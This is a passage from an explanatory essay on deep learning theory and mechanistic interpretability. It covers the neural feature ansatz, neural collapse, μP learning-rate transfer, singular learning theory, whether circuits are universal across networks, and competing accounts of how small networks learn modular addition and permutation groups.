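Other theories start from regularities in measurements. Scaling laws are the best-known example. Another concerns which parts of the input the first layer picks up. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed what is now the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). For the first layer, a general version is

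*W*₁ᵀ*W*₁ ∝ (E[∇*f*(*x*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ])^*α*

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) measures how much the output would change if we slightly changed each number in the input. Multiplying the gradient by its transpose and averaging over the data (E) gives the matrix on the right, which shows which input directions affect the output most. The matrix on the left shows how strongly the first layer responds to each direction. According to the ansatz, the two are proportional once we raise the right-hand matrix to some power *α*. For example, if a network's output depends on the first of two inputs but not the second, the first layer should respond only to the first.

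The ansatz can be proved from the conservation law in one case, a two-layer linear network whose layers start in balance, meaning that *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ equals *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂. The conservation law keeps them equal during training. The matrix of averaged gradients is *W*₁ᵀ*W*₂ᵀ*W*₂*W*₁, and replacing *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ with *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ turns it into (*W*₁ᵀ*W*₁)². Its square root is *W*₁ᵀ*W*₁, the left-hand side of the ansatz, so *α* is ½.

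Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that with *L* layers the power is 1/*L*. If the layers start out of balance, the ansatz still becomes true in the long run, provided that training includes weight decay. They also construct nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely but violate the ansatz. Simon and colleagues describe it as inexact, though often strikingly accurate about the directions the first layer responds to most. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers a replacement, derived from first principles, that applies to any weight matrix in a network trained with weight decay.

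If the averaged gradients drive feature learning, a model with no neurons should also be able to learn features from them. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) tests this with a model that alternates between fitting the data and reweighting its inputs by the averaged gradients. The model learns modular arithmetic, and its accuracy on new examples jumps after a delay, as it does in neural networks. This supports the idea that the matrix of averaged gradients captures something important about feature learning, even if the exact formula turns out to be different.

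### Neural collapse

Another regularity, called neural collapse, appears in the last hidden layer of an image classifier late in training. The layer gives nearly the same activations to all images of a class, so each class shrinks towards its mean. The class means also spread out evenly to form a simplex, a shape whose corners are all the same distance apart. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. For *C* classes, the angle between any two means, measured from the centre of the simplex, has a cosine of −1/(*C* − 1).

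Nam and colleagues sketch why the activations end up in so few dimensions. Tiny starting weights make the conserved matrix close to zero, so the last two layers of a linear network must use the same number of independent directions. The final layer needs only one per class, so the layer before it keeps only that many. This argument is informal and does not explain the even spacing by itself. Simon and colleagues cite a separate result for the spacing, that the simplex minimises the loss when training uses the standard classification loss and a little weight decay. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) connects the two empirical laws by proposing that the averaged gradients of the neural feature ansatz cause a similar collapse in earlier layers.

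### Learning rates that transfer across widths

Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the width. Finding a good learning rate takes many trial runs, and each run takes a lot of compute if the model is large. Trand error on a small model takes less compute, but under the usual conventions the best learning rate falls as the width grows. In a wider layer, each neuron adds up more inputs, and one training step shifts their weights in a coordinated way, so the same learning rate has a larger effect.

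Theorists dealt with this by writing the learning rate as a constant multiplied by a power of the width. They then worked out which powers keep training stable while still letting it change the network as the width goes to infinity. Every acceptable choice leads to either the lazy or the rich regime. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is the set of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates that produces the rich regime. Under μP, the constant that works best for a narrow network should also work best for a wide one. Simon and colleagues show this for transformers trained on Wikipedia text, where the best learning rate hardly changed with width under μP but did change under the usual conventions. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one.

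The theory still doesn't fully explain this success. It describes infinitely wide networks, but engineers need the best settings to stop changing by the modest widths of their trial models. Some evidence suggests that a few statistics of the network stabilize at modest widths and largely determine the best settings.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critique of Simon and colleagues' paper, calls such scaling rules the notable exception in a field with few practical results. The critic argues that even these rules could have come from experiments or a toy model, and deep learning engineers reported that the academic theories had not helped them with language models. The critic soon conceded that this had been too harsh on the research into infinite limits, because some of its predictions had held up in practice. That research remains the clearest case of a theory of training producing results that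 engineers could use.

### Universal phenomena

The fifth body of work looks for behaviour that different systems share. Diffusion models, for instance, generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Simon and colleagues report that transformers and convolutional networks, despite their different architectures, produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise.

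This suggests that the explanation lies in something the models have in common. Theorists have made accurate predictions about what diffusion models generate by assuming only a few shared tendencies, such as relying on nearby pixels. But matching pictures do not show that the models contain the same circuits.

### Singular learning theory

Another programme starts from singular learning theory, which Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. It begins with a probability distribution over possible weights and calculates how probability shifts towards those that fit the data, rather than following one set of weights through training. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions have many more such settings than others. If both weights in the two-weight network lie between −10 and 10, the pairs whose product is within 0.01 of zero cover about six times the area of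 those whose product is within 0.01 of 20. If all pairs are equally likely at first, a network that outputs almost nothing is therefore about six times as probable at the start as one whose weights multiply to almost exactly 20.

The theory uses a number called the learning coefficient to describe how quickly such a region shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. This number replaces the count of weights as a measure of complexity, because that count is misleading when many weights are redundant. Developmental interpretability, which grew out of mechanistic interpretability, applies these ideas to training. Researchers in this field treat training as a series of abrupt transitions between regions of the loss landscape, and they hope to use these transitions to detect when new structure forms inside the network.

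*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of essays, argues that classical learning theory rests on wrong assumptions and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory. The main difficulty is that singular learning theory describes learning as spreading probability over weights, which is not how networks learn. For example, gradient descent with small steps from (3, 0) always ends close to (5, 4), while the probabilistic account spreads probability along the whole curve of weights whose product is 20. Nobody has established how closely the two agree in large networks. Simon and colleagues regard the programme as an attempt at the same goal with different tools.

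### Objections to the project

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, and some take the lack of one as a sign that none exists. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* traces much of this pessimism to a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that standard networks can memorise images with random labels. Classical theory said that models do well on new examples because they are limited in what they can fit, but these networks apparently had no such limit.

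Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has given theorists many new regularities to measure, and that the field now attracts more people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. Other sciences also took decades to develop. These are reasons not to give up, but they don't show that the present approach will work. The critic in *Quick Paper Review* points out that most of the approach's results so far explain facts that experimenters already knew.

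Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but they expect theories of individual parts to be useful before then, as μP already is. Similarly, a chemist can benefit from knowing that matter is made of atoms without deriving every reaction from it.

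Others argue that we need a theory of data instead, since whatever lets a network generalise must reflect patterns in its training data. In a comment on *Quick Paper Review*, one reader argued that sophisticated theories of training have explained so little about the best language models because the important complexity is in the data. The critic answered that data can't explain everything, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory. The number vectors that Fu and colleagues compared support this view, since the vectors reflected both the text and the architecture.

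### What a network's computation means

We can't yet use any of these theories to work out what a network's computation means. The two-weight law is the same whether *x* is a temperature or a price. A fully collapsed classifier places cats as far from dogs as from trucks, so the geometry the theory predicts doesn't show which classes resemble each other. We can use the neural feature ansatz to find the input directions that matter, but someone still has to look at them to see that they pick out eyes or wheels.

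The critic in *Quick Paper Review* concludes that learning mechanics cannot recover the algorithm inside a particular network, so researchers could not use it to audit one. Simon and colleagues do not promise that it will, but they hope it can test assumptions that circuit research depends on, such as that features are directions and that a circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network.

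## When do two networks count as having the same circuit?

Olah and colleagues claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their claim leaves open how much the models may differ and what makes two circuits analogous.

The networks being compared may differ only in their random seed, or they may differ in hyperparameters, architecture, size, training data or task. The most ambitious comparison is between an artificial network and a brain. Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that brains might contain high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smoothness on the other. Researchers first noticed these detectors in vision models, so finding them in animals would be very strong evidence for universality. Comparing networks that differ only in seed provides little evidence about whether different architectures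 share a circuit, and even less about whether brains do.

What has to match is a separate question. For two vision networks, the possible answers include the following:

| What matches | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | Both networks give every photograph the same label |
| Features | Both have directions that respond to curves |
| Connections | In both, the weights from early to later curve detectors lie along a curve |
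| Algorithm | Both find a curve by checking for shorter curves along it, perhaps in different layers |
| Family of algorithms | Both assemble curves from smaller pieces, but one uses short curves and the other straight lines |

A match in one row doesn't guarantee a match in the others. Two networks can both detect curves and still label photographs differently. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Circuits can also correspond in when they form during training, where they sit, which other components they work with, and which region of weight space they occupy. Two circuits can match in some of these ways but not others. In Trott's experiment, attention heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times in different models, but often in different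 layers.

### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which studies small networks that learn group operations, distinguishes strong from weak universality. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models follow common underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists random seeds, hyperparameters and architecture as factors that could affect which features and circuits a model learns.

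Unlike the original claim, strong universality covers only models with similar training. Two such models with different circuits would refute it. Weak universality is harder to refute, because its defenders can always describe the shared principles more vaguely.

The meanings of "weak" and "strong" universality are not settled either. Barez and colleagues use "weak" for convergence on the same algorithms and "strong" for convergence on the same neural representations. Similar activations in two models could therefore support strong universality in their sense without showing that the models contain the same circuits.

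### Three changes to a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. It should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let *R* be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden neurons are enough:

*h*₁ = *R*(*a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = *R*(*b* − *a*)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The first neuron detects *a* without *b*, and the second detects *b* without *a*.

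**Permuting the neurons.** Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, changes only their numbering. The outputs, features, connections and algorithm stay the same. Even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing in training favours one over another, so the first neuron of one network need not correspond to the first neuron of another. Trott makes the same point about attention heads, whose numbering within a layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer.

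**Rotating a layer.** Now suppose that an earlier layer, with no nonlinear function, stores the inputs as the pair (*a*, *b*). We can rotate this pair by 45 degrees, so that the layer stores

((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*b* − *a*)/√2)

and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The two hidden neurons then behave exactly as before. Someone who inspected the stored numbers one at a time would find a sum and a difference where the original network had *a* and *b*. But each input still has its own direction in the layer, which now lies between the axes. The features are the same if a feature is a direction, and different if a feature has to be a single neuron.

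We can't apply this rotation to the hidden neurons. Their totals before *R* is applied are *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and the rotation would turn them into 0 and √2(*b* − *a*). When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, *R* would then give zero for both neurons, just as it does when both inputs are 0. The network would produce the same output in both cases, whatever the later weights were. Bereska and Gavves say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats the neurons' own axes differently from other directions. According to Barez and colleagues, the hidden layers of a transformer's MLP blocks have a privileged basis but the residual stream does not.

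**Replacing the algorithm.** A different network gives the same outputs:

*h*₁ = *R*(*a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = *R*(*a* + *b* − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

In the new network, the first neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and the second corrects the count when both are. The features, connections and algorithm have all changed. Ablating either neuron in the original network causes one wrong answer out of four, but ablating the counting neuron in the new one causes three. The new hidden layer also has the same activations for *a* alone as for *b* alone, so they can't be used to tell which input was on.

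Even the outputs match only on the four intended inputs. If *a* and *b* are both ½, the original network outputs 0 and the replacement outputs 1. At a coarse enough level, though, the two networks are still the same, since each computes whether its inputs differ.

### How a loose definition makes everything match

Whether a universality claim holds depends on how much detail we use to describe the networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that we can describe any network as a single step that turns the input into the output. At that level, all networks with the same outputs have the same mechanism. At the other extreme, a description that includes every weight fits only one network. A useful claim needs a level of detail between these, so it has to state what counts as equivalent and make a prediction that could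 fail.

A description can also be too loose in a less obvious way. Researchers often use a framework called causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They choose a variable in the algorithm and a way of translating the network's activations into that variable. They run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly hold the variable with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

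Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input. The counting network violates this assumption, but the researchers show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy it.

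They also tried the test on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The models could not do this, but they matched the proposed algorithm perfectly when the translation was a small neural network. When the researchers allowed only linear translations, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. Allowing only linear translations makes the test informative, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that break this assumption, but says there was no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly.

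Sun and Toneva propose a stricter standard: two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this without writing the interpretations down, they make variants of each model by changing only parts outside its circuit, then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. Similarity is how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if a model's own variants are always more similar and 1 if they are more similar only half the time.

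To check the test against known answers, they built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the hand-designed algorithms sorted the list, and two detected duplicates by counting. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

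The researchers then applied the test to a sentence-completion task like the one about Juana and Kristi. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of open models made for research. Earlier circuit studies had found that each family used its own circuit. The test results were consistent with this finding, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. The researchers relied on the earlier studies to determine which parts of these models lay outside the circuit, so an error in those studies could affect the scores.

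### Features that usually occur together

Olah and colleagues also point out that different features can be highly correlated, such as a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies. Suppose that out of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 contain both fur and a dog's body, 20 contain only fur, 20 contain only a dog's body, and the rest contain neither. Perfect detectors would have a correlation of 0.98. If one network had the fur detector and another had the body detector, comparing their activations would suggest that the networks had learned the same feature.

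The 40 photographs on which the detectors disagree would reveal the mistake, as would artificial images of fur coats or bronze dogs. Olah and colleagues therefore want researchers to characterise a feature carefully in several models before they call it universal. To show that a circuit is universal, researchers would also have to find matching features across several layers, connected by the same pattern of weights.

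### Universality in physics

In physics, "universality" means something else. When a liquid and its vapour are heated together under pressure, their densities approach each other and become equal at a critical temperature *T*꜀. Just below it,

density difference ∝ (*T*꜀ − *T*)^*β*

The critical temperature varies greatly from fluid to fluid, but the exponent *β* is about 0.33 for all of them. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) describes how the curves for different fluids coincide once rescaled around the critical point. Some magnets lose their magnetisation with the same exponent. Physicists put systems with the same set of exponents into one universality class.

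Renormalisation explains this. We can model a magnet as a grid of atoms that each point up or down. We replace every block of nine atoms with one arrow that points the way most of them do, work out how the new arrows influence one another, and repeat. Each round discards detail, and most differences between materials fade. According to *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014), the behaviour that remains depends mostly on the symmetry of the original problem.

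*Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) identifies this kind of universality with what philosophers call multiple realisability, where very different systems have the same large-scale behaviour. Water molecules don't correspond to the atoms of a magnet, and physicists don't need them to, but Olah's universality requires the small parts to correspond.

The physicist's kind of universality can therefore hold where Olah's fails, as may be the case for the diffusion models that generate nearly identical images. *Emergence* (2025) lists this among the "curses of universality", because when many mechanisms lead to the same large-scale behaviour, we cannot tell from that behaviour which one is at work.

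Theory-level explanation does not always require circuits to recur across networks. Scaling laws and the two-weight conservation law could hold even if every trained model had different circuits. But a theory that predicts which features will form needs at least weak universality, because otherwise there would be nothing general to predict.

Simon and colleagues discuss both kinds of universality together and compare them to renormalisation and to convergent evolution, in which species with similar problems arrive at similar solutions. Convergent evolution is closer to weak universality. For example, bats and birds both have wings, but a bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers and a bird's is made of feathers.

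Even if researchers found a large-scale law that doesn't mention circuits, they could still explain how a particular network works by studying its circuits. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) similarly argues that universality is compatible with reduction, the derivation of a system's behaviour from a more basic theory.

### What is at stake

Olah and colleagues imagine that if universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could use a "periodic table of visual features" across models. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. The truth may also lie in between, with some lessons carrying over and others having to be learned again for each model.

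Much interpretability research studies small models because they are easier to analyze. Chughtai and colleagues expect findings from small models to transfer to the models people use if universality holds. If it fails, they think researchers should turn to automated methods that can work on large models directly. Using their test on the sentence-completion task, Sun and Toneva found a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters equivalent to one with 160 million, so researchers could study a model about a seventeenth of the size. This result applies only to that task, because models that are equivalent on one task can differ on another.

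Even under strong universality, two models could store identical features and circuits in a different order or along rotated axes, as in the tiny network. Researchers would need to match up the parts before applying what they had learned from one model to the other. Under weak universality, they would know what kind of circuit to look for but would have to find out which version each model had. Barez and colleagues warn that in this case even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

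Trott argues that even if automated tools were good enough for researchers to analyse every model from scratch, they would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble one another and differ. Trott hopes for something like a family tree of models that predicts which pairs share mechanisms, and in what respects. Testing its predictions about seeds would require several training runs of the same model, which are not available for most models.

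## Do networks trained on the same small task learn the same algorithm?

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train hundreds on one task and analyze how each one works. The most studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*, the modulus. On a clock face *p* is 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Several teams have reverse-engineered networks that do modular addition and given conflicting accounts of how they work.

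### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This sudden generalisation, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

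By then the network was placing numbers on circles and adding angles. Each circle has a Fourier frequency *k*, the number of times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 wrap around it. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. For each frequency, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding, a learned table that turns each input number into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
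2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights turn the result back by *wc*. This gives a score, or logit, proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the highest score goes to the *c* that equals *a* + *b* modulo *p*.

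Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, for which the correct answer is 1. If each frequency contributes 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the scores are:

| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 1.25 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −2.25 |
| 4 or 5 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.55 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, but 0 and 2 score close to the correct answer, 1, because they are next to it on that circle. They are further from it on the other circle, so adding those scores widens the gap. Using several frequencies matters much more when the modulus is large. With *p* = 113 and only *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 2.000 and its neighbours 1.997. The transformer used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 10 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 5.2.

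The cosine formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The evidence about individual neurons was a little weaker. A formula that used a single frequency and included products of sines and cosines described 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well. Later researchers disagreed mainly about where these products come from.

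Knowing the circuit also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but it relied more and more on the five frequencies. Its test loss then fell suddenly as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The circuit had therefore formed well before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularisation did not grok.

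### From modular addition to any group

The numbers modulo *p* form a group under addition, called a cyclic group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, *S*₅, in which the order of combination matters.

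Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It relies on group representations, which map each element *g* to a matrix *ρ*(*g*) so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network looks up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*), and scores each candidate *c* by the trace of *ρ*(*abc*⁻¹), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*, because the matrix is then the identity. In a cyclic group the matrices are rotations. A rotation by *θ* has trace 2cos *θ*, so the algorithm gives exactly the scores in the table above.

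Every finite group has a finite set of irreducible group representations, from which all its other representations can be built. For modular addition, these correspond to the frequencies. *S*₅ has a one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and several larger ones, including a four-dimensional one called "standard".

The team tested the proposal on seven groups: two cyclic groups, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. For each group, they trained MLPs and transformers, using four seeds for each architecture. On average, the group representations a network used accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variance in its embedding and output weights. The evidence for matrix multiplication was less direct. Only 8 to 17 per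 cent of the variance in the MLP neurons' activity matched the product *ρ*(*ab*), and most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately. But in the *S*₅ network they studied most closely, removing the product for the standard group representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

They then trained 50 more MLPs on *S*₅, changing only the seed. The group representations these networks learned varied. Most learned two, typically sign and standard, but some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The researchers had expected networks to learn group representations with fewer dimensions, but this was only a tendency. Networks also learned the standard group representation more often than another four-dimensional one that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. In the wider comparison, transformers learned fewer group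 representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the results supported weak universality and counted against strong universality. The case against strong universality is clearer for *S*₅ than for modular addition. With a prime modulus, we can turn frequency 1 into frequency 2 by relabelling every number *a* as 2*a*, and addition still works. A network that uses only frequency 1 is therefore equivalent to one that uses only frequency 2, apart from their labels. But no relabelling can turn a one-dimensional group representation of *S*₅ into a four-dimensional one.

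### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea that networks all learn the same algorithm, even for modular addition, in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the rotation method the Clock. It has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on other inputs. For addition modulo 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention weights were fixed. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

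The version with fixed attention appeared to use a different algorithm, which the team named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, although it may point the opposite way. The network then doubles this angle using absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

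|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, lowers the score of the correct answer when the inputs lie far apart on the circle. With *p* = 7 and the same doubling of scores as before, the pairs (4, 4), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all add up to 1, and the Clock scores the correct answer 2.00 for all three. At frequency 1 the Pizza scores it 2.00, 1.25 and 0.45. The score for (2, 6) is low because the midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices of the pizza meet. At frequency 2, however, 2 and 6 are neighbours, and the score for this pair rises to 1.80. A network with several circles, each at a different frequency, can therefore make up for a low score on one circle with a higher score on another.

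The team had three kinds of evidence that the two models differed:

| Test | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging *a*'s embedding and *b*'s | 99% | 33% |
| Spread in the correct answer's score among pairs the same distance apart, relative to the overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles left in the embedding | 91% | 100% |

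When single circles were isolated in the model with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour at a fairly sharp boundary, which came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles. This comparison covered only networks with clean circular embeddings, which made up about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left them for later work.

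### Cosets in permutation networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the permutation experiments with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the permutations of five objects that leave object 5 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the permutations that move object 5 to place 1 form a coset.

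To see how a neuron can use cosets, suppose we apply permutation *y* and then permutation *x*. Object 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when *y* moves it to some place *i* and *x* moves whatever is in place *i* to place 1. One kind of neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from *y*, depending on where *y* sends object 5. From *x* it receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place *x* moves to place 1. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match. Together, 25 neuron types like this can determine where every object ends up.

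The team trained 128 networks on *S*₅ and 100 on *S*₆, the permutations of six objects. More than 99 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 *S*₅ networks.

The team also tested the mechanism through interventions. If a neuron only needs to detect whether its two inputs cancel, reversing the signs of both should not affect accuracy, but reversing one should ruin it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in the first test and fell to 0 in the second. In a normal network, a neuron misses half of the cases where its inputs fail to cancel, because it outputs zero for negative totals. Replacing its activation function with an absolute value should therefore help, and it cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.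 Stander and colleagues argue that this improvement would not be expected if the network multiplied matrices. Apart from the sign group representation, they found no evidence of stored matrices or of matrix multiplication.

They also showed that the network's scores could not be used to tell which of the two accounts was right. For the standard group representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace for *abc*⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets of this kind produces the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace.

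In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each account left out part of the structure. The standard group representation of *S*₅ acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, and its matrices shuffle these vectors just as the permutations shuffle the objects. A neuron's input from one permutation is the projection of a shuffled vector onto a fixed direction. With only five vectors, this input can take at most five values, one for each coset. The coset pattern therefore comes from the group representation, although the network doesn't multiply whole matrices.

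The team tested each explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying every input would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should allow a faster calculation that still guarantees high accuracy. On *S*₅, the program based on the team's own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The team could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. A high guarantee is strong evidence for the new explanation, but for over half of the networks the guarantee was below 95 per cent.

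### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) looked for a description that would cover the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention. It started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, we can find an answer from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the first limits the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these lists is a coset, and only 10 is in both.

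A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of its circles. With *p* = 7 and a correct answer of 1, frequency 1 gives positive scores only to 0, 1 and 2. Frequency 2 gives them only to 4, 1 and 5, which are neighbours on its circle, so 1 is the only number that gets a positive score from both.

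This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than a tenth of the maximum score. In trained transformers and MLPs with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

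They also fitted simple waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers. In MLPs, they could replace all the neurons with these fits and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, simple waves described the first MLP layer well, but fitting later layers also required terms that combine the two inputs, as in the Clock. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

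The researchers call their account an abstract algorithm and compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could implement it. The two readings agree at this level partly because the description leaves out the step where they differ. The description still makes a prediction about the number of frequencies, and that prediction could have failed. The researchers conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other groups, but did not test the groups between cyclic and permutation groups.

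### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went back to that disputed step. They assume that a neuron in the first MLP layer receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*:

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*)

Here *φ* and *ψ* are phases, which determine the values of *a* and *b* to which the neuron responds most. If the phases are equal, this expands to

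cos *φ* (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) − sin *φ* (sin *wa* + sin *wb*)

All neurons with the same frequency then receive mixtures of the same two bracketed numbers. These are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, and such sums fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases vary independently, the neurons receive mixtures of four numbers, the sine and cosine of *wa* and of *wb*. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each input moves round its own circle. The team proved that, under mild conditions on the phases, the neurons' inputs almost surely form one of these two shapes.

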